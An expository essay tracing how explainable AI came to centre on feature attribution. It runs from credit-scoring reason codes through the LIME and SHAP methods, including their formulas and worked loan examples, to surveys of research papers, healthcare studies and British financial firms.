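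The booklet treats reason codes as only one part of interpretability. Driverless AI could also draw a small decision tree that imitated the whole model, and could plot how one customer's prediction would change as a single feature varied. For the customer in the example, the plot showed a high risk of default at any credit limit. A bank couldn't have learned from the five reasons alone that lowering the limit would still leave the risk high.

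H2O.ai promoted reason codes with regulated customers in mind. Its datasheet *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) advertises codes that "may be appropriate for use in regulated industry". The company kept the term when it added Shapley values, which *How to explain a model with H2O Driverless AI* describes as "likely suitable for creating reason codes and adverse action codes". The June 2026 edition of the booklet by Hall and colleagues still introduces reason codes with the example of the rejected credit card.

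DataRobot, a competitor, had launched a feature called Reason Codes in November 2016. In its press release, DataRobot promised users "the exact evidence a model relied on for any prediction". Becker (2016), in *A New Frontier*, presented the feature without mentioning credit. One of his examples was a business trying to keep its customers. If the codes showed that one customer was worried about cost and another was annoyed by a fault, the business could offer the first a discount and have technical support call the second. His other example was a baseball team trying to understand why a player's prospects had fallen.

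DataRobot later changed the name. *Prediction Explanations*, part of its documentation for programmers, notes that the tool "was previously referred to using the Reason Codes API" and that programmers should replace the old commands with the new ones. Each explanation consists of a feature, its value and a strength. The user can set the maximum number of explanations for each prediction, and the sample code sets it to two. The user can also limit explanations to predictions above or below chosen thresholds, so that the software explains only the extreme cases.

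This is direct evidence that the meaning of "explanation" narrowed, at least in one company's product. The term "reason code" clearly refers to a particular kind of output, so someone who receives one might wonder what else there is to know. DataRobot used "prediction explanation", a name for the whole category, for a list of feature scores. DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations overview* cautions that the calculations "do not fully explain how a prediction is computed", but a programmer can ask the software for explanations and get feature scores without reading that caution.

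### Did explainable AI get the habit from credit?

The short list of factors is much older than LIME and SHAP. Lenders were choosing reasons by comparing each factor with an average more than thirty years before either method appeared, and HNC was doing something similar for neural networks by 1990. DataRobot's XEMP method still varies one feature at a time and compares the result with an average case. Credit and AI software are also linked by the same companies and the same term, "reason codes", which a bank would have found in the menu of a machine-learning product it bought in 2017.

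It is harder to show that credit practice caused researchers to favour feature attribution. Changing an input and watching the output is an obvious way to study any black box, and Levey mentions it as an existing technique, with a medical diagnosis as his example. Researchers could easily have arrived at feature scores without drawing on credit practice. Heat maps for images came from a field that had no reason codes. Even in business software, the shared vocabulary may partly reflect marketing, since H2O.ai had good reason to use words that banks already knew.

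Credit practice more plausibly influenced people who worked on models for regulated firms. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the laws relevant to such work, and describes explainable machine learning as an "important, mandatory, or embedded" part of commercial modelling in industries like financial services. These people already knew what a finished explanation should look like, and needed a way to produce it for models that were no longer additive. H2O.ai took the name and format of its explanations from lending, and the calculation from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME.

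## How do LIME and SHAP turn a prediction into feature scores?

LIME fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features, using a rule from game theory. Each method's paper starts with a broad idea of explanation and reaches a list of scores within a few pages.

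### What the two papers count as an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting words or pictures that give a "qualitative understanding of the relationship between the instance's components" and the prediction. A component might be a word in a document or a patch of an image. A rule or a counterfactual fits this definition, since both connect parts of the input to the output. Similar past cases and influential training records don't, because they are about other data. The definition also excludes the model's internal steps, because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that worked for any model and therefore treated every model as a black box.

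In their narrower formal version, an explanation is a second model, g, that is simple enough to show to a person and behaves like the complex model f near the case in question. A decision tree or a list of rules could still serve as g, but a counterfactual couldn't, because it is a single changed input and makes no predictions. For the rest of the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues use only linear models with a few non-zero weights. LIME produces feature scores because of this choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that the coefficients of a linear g serve as the scores.

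In the LIME paper's first illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and a doctor sees a list of the symptoms that influenced the prediction. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the lack of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features than with a small Bayesian network, though they cite no study of this.

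Lundberg and Lee (2017) do something similar in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs an explanation model, which they define as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". A decision tree would fit this definition too, but their results cover only explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. The six existing methods they unify all have this form.

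### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into two topics, atheism and Christianity. To explain one prediction, LIME represents the post as a list with a 1 for each word. It then makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, changing the 1s for those words to 0s. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of, say, atheism. Copies that keep more words get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a weighted sum to the recorded probabilities, with a limit on how many words the sum may use. Each word's coefficient is its score. A positive coefficient means the word raises the probability of atheism in posts similar to this one.

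The general form of this calculation is a search for the g that makes the following total as small as possible:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case, ξ(x) is the explanation, and G is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from. L measures how badly g imitates f:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each copy z, f(z) is the classifier's output and g(z′) is the simple model's estimate from z′, the copy's row of ones and zeros. The factor π_x(z) sets how much an error on that copy counts. It equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The user sets σ, the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only near-identical copies have much influence.

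Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K words and to infinity beyond that, which makes K a hard limit. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a standard method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the chosen words by least squares. The right K depends on how much a reader can take in. K was 6 in one test with people recruited online, and the Federal Reserve similarly advises stopping at about four reasons.

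In the newsgroup example, LIME's scores showed that a prediction depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts from the same collection but on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects, so a developer who saw only the first figure would have trusted the classifier.

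To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any one case, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A rival method that deleted words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because deleting a single word often changed nothing. The test is weaker evidence about large neural networks, because nobody has a list of the right words to check against.

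Ribeiro and colleagues also name situations that LIME can't handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches of the picture on and off won't reveal the reason, because no patch is responsible. A model may also curve so sharply near the case that no weighted sum fits it. LIME can measure how well g fits the copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing that measurement to the user.

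### The additive form and the Shapley value

SHAP has the same kind of output. Lundberg and Lee write the explanation model as

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

where M is the number of features. Each z′ᵢ is 1 if the feature has its actual value and 0 if the method treats it as missing. The constant φ₀ is the output with every feature missing, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. LIME with a linear g fits this form, as do two methods for neural networks and three that already used game theory. Saliency maps, which colour the pixels of an image by their influence on the output, also give one number per input, though the numbers needn't add up to the prediction.

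Lundberg and Lee choose the scores with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In one of their examples, three men answer quiz questions, and the group earns a dollar for each correct answer by its best player. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5. If the best player joins before the second-best, he adds $5 and the second-best adds nothing. If the second-best joins first, he adds $4 and the best player adds only $1. Each man's share is the average of what he adds over all the orders in which the three could join, which gives $3, $2 and $0.

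For a prediction, the features take the place of the players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the features in S, and the first bracket is that change's weight. The weight is the fraction of the M! possible orders of learning the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The weights for each feature therefore add up to 1, and its score is a weighted average of these changes. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) still defines SHAP by this formula. In its sample output for a forecast of a household's energy use, the previous week's use has a score of +0.23, the time of year −0.15 and the number of holidays +0.08.

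### Why Lundberg and Lee call the solution unique

Lundberg and Lee require three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the constant add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case, such as a word that isn't in the post, gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its score must not fall.

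Replacing one input at a time, as HNC does, breaks local accuracy because the scores for a bankruptcy and a default could both be zero. Dividing the total equally among all the features keeps local accuracy but breaks consistency, because a change in one feature's effect can lower the scores of all the others. Lundberg and Lee built on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young to prove that only Shapley values have all three properties.

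The proof applies only to additive explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer one number per feature to a rule, a past case or a counterfactual. It also takes v as given, so the user must first decide how to represent a missing feature.

Most models can't run with a blank input, and there are several ways to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over cases that share the known values. To simplify the computation, they often assume that the features are independent and fill the gaps with values from the data at large. A third option is to take all the missing values from a single reference case. Sarpong and Commey point out that the first two definitions give the same answer only if the features are independent.

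Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, in a town where the postcode reveals a person's income exactly. An applicant's income puts her rating 20 points below the average. If the missing values come from the whole town, income scores −20 and postcode scores 0. If they come only from people who match her on the known feature, learning the postcode alone lowers the expected rating by 20, so the two features split the 20-point drop and score −10 each. Both sets of scores are Shapley values and satisfy the theorem, but only the second attributes part of the decision to the postcode.

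Lundberg and Lee also appealed to intuition. They put the quiz example to 52 people, and asked another 30 about a sickness score that was 2 for a patient with both fever and cough but 5 for a patient with only one of them. In both cases, the most common answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of the rival methods. A referee, in the NIPS reviews of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), objected that the examples favoured SHAP and described one that didn't. In that example, part of a neural network detects a pattern in images and outputs zero because the image is random noise. A person might give every pixel a score of zero, whereas SHAP may give positive scores to pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest.

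### The 1982 rule as a Shapley value

There is a short proof that the Federal Reserve's gaps equal the Shapley values on an additive scorecard. Let sⱼ be the applicant's points on factor j and mⱼ the average points of all applicants on that factor. Fill in missing factors with the answers of applicants drawn at random, whether or not they resemble this one. Since the total is a sum, the expected total when only the factors in S are known is

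v(S) = (sum of sⱼ for the factors in S) + (sum of mⱼ for the other factors).

When factor i becomes known, mᵢ drops out and sᵢ replaces it. Nothing else changes, so

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = sᵢ − mᵢ

for every S. The Shapley value is an average of these differences. They are all the same, so the average is sᵢ − mᵢ, the gap in the 1982 interpretation.

For the applicant with 170 points in the previous section, the Shapley values are therefore the gaps listed there: −18 for payment history, −25 for residence, −2 for references and −5 for debt. The constant φ₀ is the average total of 220. If the values for missing factors come from applicants who only just passed, the Shapley values are the gaps from the Board's other method, by the same proof.

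Lundberg and Lee state the result for any weighted sum, such as the loan model in the first section. They give φ₀ as the model's own constant, but the scores add up to the prediction only if φ₀ is the average prediction. Another referee was puzzled that SHAP didn't return the weights of a model that was already readable. It didn't because SHAP measures scores relative to a baseline, the average prediction. If a scorecard gives 20 points for owning a home and half of all applicants own one, SHAP gives a homeowner +10 and a tenant −10.

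### Splitting a joint effect

For a simple scorecard, then, SHAP adds nothing to a calculation lenders were already doing in the 1980s. It differs from that calculation once factors interact. Suppose the lender now takes 40 points from anyone with both a short residence and a high debt, and the applicant has both. The total drops from 170 to 130. Let the baseline be a reference applicant with average points on every factor and neither problem.

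If residence becomes known before debt, it triggers no penalty, and the full 40 points fall on debt when it follows. In the opposite order they fall on residence. Each order makes up half of all the possible orders, so

penalty share of residence = ½ · 0 + ½ · (−40) = −20,

and debt gets the same. Adding the earlier gaps gives −45 for residence, −25 for debt, −18 for payment history and −2 for references, which takes the reference total of 220 down to 130.

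The equal split is a convention. Neither factor lowers the score by 20 points on its own, and an applicant who fixed either one would regain all 40, because the penalty requires both. The split also depends on the baseline. If the reference applicant also has a short residence, the whole penalty is attributed to debt, because only debt then differs between the two applicants.

Other methods divide the same 40 points differently. Changing one factor at a time assigns the full penalty to each factor, so the two scores together count it twice. LIME's scores depend on the width of its neighbourhood. The table below uses a width that gives a copy with one of the two factors changed a quarter of the original's weight, and a copy with both changed a sixteenth.

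| Method | Residence | Debt | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | −40 | −40 | −80 |
| LIME, with the weights above | −32 | −32 | −64 |
| Shapley value | −20 | −20 | −40 |

LIME's fitted sum also has a constant of 25.6, so its estimate for the applicant is −38.4 instead of −40, which slightly violates local accuracy. Each LIME score approaches −40 as σ shrinks, and is −20 if all copies count equally.

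Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make LIME's regression return the Shapley values in every case. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three has a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. The original and the baseline have infinite weight, which forces the fitted sum to match the model at both. LIME's weights keep falling with distance from the original, but the Shapley weights rise again near the baseline, so SHAP's scores account for the whole distance between the applicant and the baseline and are less "local" than LIME's. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) compared the two sets of weights on a decision tree with ten features and found that some effects changed direction.

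### Who had the idea first?

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, of the University of Ljubljana, used Shapley values to explain predictions seven years before the SHAP paper. In a 2016 workshop paper, Lundberg and Lee presented their work as an extension of Štrumbelj's method.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) set out to remove the false zeros that come from hiding one feature at a time. HNC's method had this flaw, as did one that Kononenko had helped to develop. The paper's example is a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, in a case where both are 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the output at 1, so both inputs get a score of zero even though they determine the output.

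Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this by hiding every possible combination of features. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the model's average output is 3/4. Its output for this case is 1, which leaves a difference of 1/4 to explain. They divided each joint effect equally among the features involved, reasoning that it wouldn't exist without all of them, so each input gets 1/8. They then proved that this method always gives the Shapley value.

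The number of combinations doubles with every extra feature. A model with 23 features, as in the FICO data from the first section, has more than eight million. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided most of this work by sampling. Their program picks a random order of the features and a random other case. It gives that case the applicant's values for every feature before feature i in that order, runs the model, switches feature i to the applicant's value, and runs the model again. The average difference between the two outputs approaches the Shapley value over many repetitions. Even with the most erratic model possible, about 65,000 repetitions per feature would put 99% of the scores within 0.01 of the true value.

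Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, also showed that for an additive model the method gives the familiar gap from the average. They traced that formula to a regression textbook from 1982, the same year as the Federal Reserve's interpretation. Doctors had a related tool, the nomogram, which is a chart for adding up the effects of several factors. The paper cites one for logistic regression from 1978. So people in medicine, as well as in credit, were used to reading a prediction as a sum of contributions. Researchers outside Ljubljana were also extending the idea to harder models. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) calculated such contributions for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

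The 2013 paper also reports an experiment with 122 computer science students. In each of two rounds, they studied seven examples of a model's predictions and then made four predictions themselves. The examples included feature scores only in the second round. One task was to predict how often crickets chirp, which depended only on temperature. Cricket length and humidity scored zero in all seven examples, so students could tell from the scores that neither mattered. Students in every group made smaller errors when they had the scores. Practice in the first round may have helped, although Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this unlikely with such simple tasks.

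### Why didn't the earlier work spread?

Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, suggests three reasons: fewer people recognised explainable AI as a field, the papers came without code, and the method was too slow for images and text.

Speed is the weakest of these for tabular data. In the 2010 tests, most explanations took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. The main exception was a set of heart records with 279 features, where one explanation could take more than an hour. LIME could also be slow, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network.

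The lack of public code is a more convincing explanation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote a Java program but didn't offer it in their papers, whereas the LIME and SHAP papers both linked to public code. A bank's analyst could have rebuilt the sampling method from a page of instructions, but few people do that for a technique they have never heard of.

The method also seems to have been little known. The 2010 paper introduces explanation as a kind of "data postprocessing", a phrase that someone looking for work on explainable AI was unlikely to search for. In 2016 three other researchers independently proposed an almost identical sampling method. A year later, one of the SHAP paper's referees called its use of the Shapley value "very novel", although the paper describes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method.

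Molnar credits LIME with starting the interest in explainable AI, then adds that the two may only have coincided. The central calculation behind SHAP had been in print since 2010, so a new formula can't explain why feature scores became popular when they did.

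## How common did feature attribution become in research and in firms?

Feature attribution led research on new explanation methods until about 2020, then lost that lead at three of the main machine-learning conferences. It was still well ahead in 2024 in healthcare studies and in British finance, where people mostly apply methods that others have invented.

### Papers that introduced new methods

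*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A search of the titles for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability" found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a machine-learning model. The review sorted the methods into 14 types by what the user sees, such as a rule, a decision tree, an example or a sentence. Feature importance was the most common type, and most methods explained single predictions.

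Feature importance here means a set of scores, like the ones for the refused loan. Nauta and colleagues put heat maps and localizations in separate categories. A heat map spreads the scores over at least two dimensions, for instance over the pixels of an X-ray. A localization marks the parts of the input that mattered, for instance with a box around a fracture, but doesn't score them. Many heat maps are also feature attributions, so feature attribution as a whole had a larger share than the feature importance category alone. Some heat maps show activity inside the network instead and don't count toward that share.

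Nauta and colleagues had no separate category for counterfactuals. They classed each one by its form, so a counterfactual in words and a counterfactual image went into different categories. Their categories therefore can't show whether researchers neglected counterfactuals.

The review found only eight papers from 2014 and 2015 together. The number rose steadily from 2016, when LIME was published and DARPA issued its call for proposals, and jumped in 2018. Part of the rise may reflect a change in vocabulary, since Nauta and colleagues note that researchers may not yet have been using terms like "explainable AI" in the first two years.

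Feature scores also had more ready-made tests than other explanations. Nauta and colleagues found six ways to check, without human subjects, whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Researchers had used all six on feature importance, and three of them mainly on feature importance and heat maps. One of these three deletes features from the input in order of their scores and records how quickly the model's output changes. If the scores are right, deleting the top few should change the output a lot. There is no obvious way to run this test on an explanation that cites a similar past borrower, because a past case doesn't rank the applicant's features. Researchers who proposed other kinds of explanation therefore had fewer standard ways to show that they were faithful, which may have helped feature attribution keep its lead. The tests may also be a result of that lead, since people write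 tests for the methods they work on.

### The same field in 2023 and 2024

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at 617 explainability papers published in 2023 and 2024 at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A paper could count under several topics.

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% |
| Feature attribution and saliency maps | 18% |
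| Influence of training data | 2% |

The first row includes work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many simpler patterns that researchers hope people can interpret. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many of these papers also use the label "mechanistic interpretability", so adding the first two rows would count some papers twice. They found similar broad trends at CVPR and ACL, the leading conferences on computer vision and language processing.

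A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the papers. After a keyword search of the abstracts, it judged whether each paper was mainly about explainability and then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 70% to 96%, and 25 answers across 20 questions are too few to test any one question well. Mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution are only about six papers apart, so their order means little. Concept-based work is about 80 papers ahead of feature attribution, a gap that sorting errors could produce only if most of them went in the same direction.

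The difference between the two reviews' figures is not a valid measure of the decline. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method, and classed them by the form of the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues also included other papers on explainability, and classed them by topic. A method that finds human concepts in a network and displays them as a heat map could count as a heat map in the first review and as concept-based in the second.

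Feature attribution made up a smaller share of papers, but the number of papers about it didn't necessarily fall. The 18% amounts to about 111 papers in two years at three conferences, whereas Nauta and colleagues found 312 new methods of every kind in seven years at twelve conferences. Researchers were still writing about feature attribution in 2024, though most of the field was working on other topics.

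### Papers that applied the methods

Many scientists take an explanation method from a software library and apply it to a model they built for another purpose, such as predicting a disease. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) examined what these scientists mean when they call a model explainable.

One review searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied AI to a particular problem. It kept 187 that used a post-hoc method and described the model as explainable or interpretable. Of these, 152 (81%) didn't evaluate the explanations, though even a case study or a check of how well the explanation matched the model would have counted as an evaluation.

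| Method used | Papers | Papers that evaluated the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 102 | 10 |
| LIME | 17 | 3 |
| A combination, such as SHAP and LIME | 19 | 6 |
| A new method | 49 | 16 |

Only one in ten of the SHAP papers tested the explanations, compared with one in three of the papers that proposed a new method. Someone who proposes a method has to convince reviewers that it works. People who took SHAP from a library may have assumed that its developers had already tested it. Mainali and Weber object that an explanation can work well for one model and task and badly for another, so each application needs its own test.

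This is the best numerical evidence that people came to use "explainable" to mean "has feature scores". For example, a team might train a complex model to predict which patients will return to hospital, run SHAP on it and publish "An explainable model of readmission". The scores might be useful, but they don't make the model itself easier to read, and in most of the 187 papers nobody checked the scores.

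A missing test is only indirect evidence of what the researchers believed. Some may have known that SHAP was one option among many and skipped the evaluation for lack of time or space. The figures also depend on the judgement of the one person who read and classified all the papers.

The review can't show how common SHAP and LIME were, because Mainali and Weber included only papers that cited at least one of them. This excluded any paper that explained a model with rules or past cases and mentioned neither method. But the sample does allow a comparison between the two methods, and six times as many papers used SHAP as used LIME.

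Citation counts are a popular measure of a method's success, but they can be a poor guide to how often it is used. In May 2023, according to Mainali and Weber, the SHAP paper had 12,740 citations and the LIME paper had 12,504, while work on influence functions had 2,193. SHAP and LIME had nearly equal counts, although SHAP was far more common in the applied papers. Researchers also cite a method to criticise it or to compare it with their own. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the stars that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. SHAP and LIME had the most stars of ten well-known explanation tools, but a programmer can star a project with one click, without ever running the software.

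### User studies in healthcare

Reviews that don't select papers by explanation method can show how common feature attribution was. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 for studies in which people evaluated explanations from a real AI system. They found 82, all but two from 2019 or later.

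| Type of explanation | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | 58 |
| Data-centric (information about the data behind the prediction) | 20 |
| Example-based | 14 |
| Rule-based | 10 |
| Counterfactual | 8 |

Feature importance appeared in 71% of the studies, and 36 studies used nothing else. Most explanations were local. Sixty-nine studies explained only single predictions, four explained only the model as a whole, and nine did both.

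The studies were much more alike in the format of their explanations than in the technique. SHAP was the most common method, but only 17 studies used it, and Grad-CAM came second with seven. Some systems scored the columns of a patient's record, and others highlighted parts of a scan. In at least four studies, the scores came from a model that was already interpretable, so a hospital that shows its doctors feature scores isn't necessarily using a black box.

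In 50 of the 82 studies, the explanation was meant to help someone make a decision, often a diagnosis. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses is likely to want the kind of contrastive explanation that Tim Miller described. Counterfactuals can provide this, but they were the least common of the five types of explanation.

These studies don't represent all medical AI. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected 84 healthcare papers because they included no user study, and most participants in the remaining studies had medical training. Developers who test explanations on doctors have probably thought more than most about which kind of explanation to use. If so, feature importance could be even more common in the rest of the field, though nobody has counted it in the same way.

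### Financial firms in Britain

Good figures on companies are rarer, because firms don't have to publish how they explain their models. The most useful come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that responded, including banks, insurers and lenders, 75% were using AI. Among these users, 81% had some method of explaining it. The most common methods were feature importance, at 72%, and Shapley values, at 64%.

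The Bank uses "feature importance" for a general ranking of a model's features, so only Shapley values clearly fit the definition of feature attribution. But both methods rank features by importance, and neither describes how the model combines them.

More than half of the firms using AI used feature importance, and more than half used Shapley values. The exact shares are unclear because the Bank doesn't specify whether its figures, 72% for feature importance and 64% for Shapley values, cover all firms using AI or only the 81% with an explanation method. If they cover only the 81%, the shares of all firms using AI are about 58% and 52%.

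More than half of the firms also used three or more explanation methods, but those methods may have been similar, since a global ranking, SHAP and LIME would count as three and all produce lists of features. The survey counted firms, so we can't tell from it how many models came with explanations. The large international banks had a median of 49 uses of AI each, and a bank that calculated Shapley values for one credit model would count the same as a bank that did so for all 49 uses.

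The Bank writes in its results that "81% of firms use some form of explainability", as if explainability were a tool that a firm adds to a model. This is evidence of how the word had changed, since Lipton and DARPA had also used such words for a property of the model itself. A lender that relied on a readable scorecard might have had no method to report, although its model would have been easier to explain than most of the others.

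Firms that had such a tool didn't necessarily understand their AI. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technology and 34% a complete one. The Bank attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which made up a third of all uses. A bank can calculate feature scores for a supplier's model, but they won't show what data the supplier trained it on or why it chose that data.

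Firms and conference researchers also worked with different models. In the survey, 32% of AI uses relied on gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is popular for tabular data. Only 10% relied on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. In the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, the most common applications were computer vision, at 46%, and language, at 26%. Bank staff can make sense of a score for "income" or "account balance", but a score for one pixel means little by itself, so researchers who study images have more reason to look for concepts inside the network. This can explain only part of the difference, since feature importance was also common in the healthcare studies, about a third of which used images.

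The figures cover one heavily regulated industry in one country, at a time when its use of AI was changing quickly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in the series. Jakubowski (2026) reported on it that October in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*.

### Which version of the narrowing claim fits?

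Feature attribution was the most common method in the healthcare studies, in the British financial firms, and among the small group of practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. It was also the most common approach in research on new methods up to 2020. It was not the most common at the machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024, so describing all explainability research as feature attribution is out of date.

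The claim that the word "explainable" itself narrowed applies less widely. The word seems to have narrowed most among people who needed an explanation for a model but didn't study explanation. Many applied papers called a model explainable because it came with scores from SHAP or LIME. People who reviewed the research kept a much broader meaning. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand, which includes all the alternatives to feature scores.

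The Bank of England reported which methods firms used but not which ones a supervisor would accept, so these figures can't show that feature scores became accepted proof of compliance.

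## Why did practitioners choose feature attribution over the alternatives?

Practitioners mostly chose feature attribution because it was the easiest kind of explanation to produce for the models they already had. Free software could calculate the scores in a fraction of a second, and in tabular data each score came with a column name that colleagues recognised. Firms had problems with several of the alternatives they tried. Interpretable models avoided some of these problems but took more work and skill to build.

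### Who used explanations, and for what?

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had used such tools. They came from companies, universities and non-profits, most of which were members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI.

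Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the uses they heard about:

| What the model did | Explanation | Who used the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Assess insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Detect malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
| Guide cash distribution | Feature importance | Engineers |
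| Detect smiles | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Judge the sentiment of posts | Feature importance | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Check Medicare applications | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Detect objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

Bhatt and colleagues call feature attribution "feature importance", and it accounts for six of the eight uses in the table. Shapley values were the most common type. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation, though some had studied them in research. But Bhatt and colleagues had chosen to focus on local explanations, and the eight uses are a selection, so the table is only a rough guide to how rare the other kinds were.

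Engineers were the main users, and they mostly wanted to check a model before releasing it. None of the users in the table is a borrower, a driver or a patient. Feature scores suited the engineers because many of their questions were already about features. One data scientist had 60 features and wondered whether five would do as well. Another team could measure how far each feature had drifted since training, and wanted to know which of the drifting features mattered to the model. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the interviews with teams that had no explanation tools, so those interviews may have drawn out needs its product could meet.

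Some of the demand for explainability came from management. One research scientist reported that "higher-ups" had strongly advised and marketed it, and in some organisations it became a box to tick. A team in that position needs some kind of explanation but has little reason to look beyond the easiest one.

### Shapley values at a credit company

One company in the study helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Before launch, risk analysts look at its Shapley values to check that it relies on the factors a person would use. Once the model is running, loan officers can see the Shapley values for individual decisions. Customer support staff can also use them to tell applicants what went into a decision, although applicants don't see the values.

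The company turns the scores into percentages by ignoring their signs and dividing each by the total. It reports the direction separately. For the refused loan at the start, the scores were −0.26, −0.03 and +0.01. Without their signs they add up to 0.30, so the account balance gets 0.26 / 0.30, or 87%. A support worker can easily repeat that figure on the phone, but it no longer shows how large the shortfall was or that the comparison is with the average applicant.

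The company had also tried LIME, and found that its explanations clashed with people's intuition. According to Bhatt and colleagues, organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. This is a sensible way to look for faults in a model, but a poor way to choose between explanation methods, because a surprising explanation may accurately describe a model that has learned something strange. For example, at another organisation in the study, heat maps showed that a model trained to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model had learned to use the wrong part of the face.

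### What went wrong with the alternatives

Over half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding the training records behind a prediction, but only one deployed them. This was an insurer that wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers in the past. Its program scored each past driver z for a new driver x with the formula

influence of z on x = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the model's error on a driver, and ∇L measures how that error changes with a small change in each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how the slope of the total error changes with the parameters. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 10,000 parameters it has 100 million entries. The calculation was too slow to give drivers an answer while they waited.

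The results also disappointed the insurer, which had wanted to find similar drivers. Instead, the same few people with unusual records came out as influential for every driver. This can happen because a model usually fits an unusual record badly, which tends to make ∇L(z) large, and the formula includes this term in the record's score for every new driver. Such a list could help someone clean the data, but it doesn't explain an individual premium.

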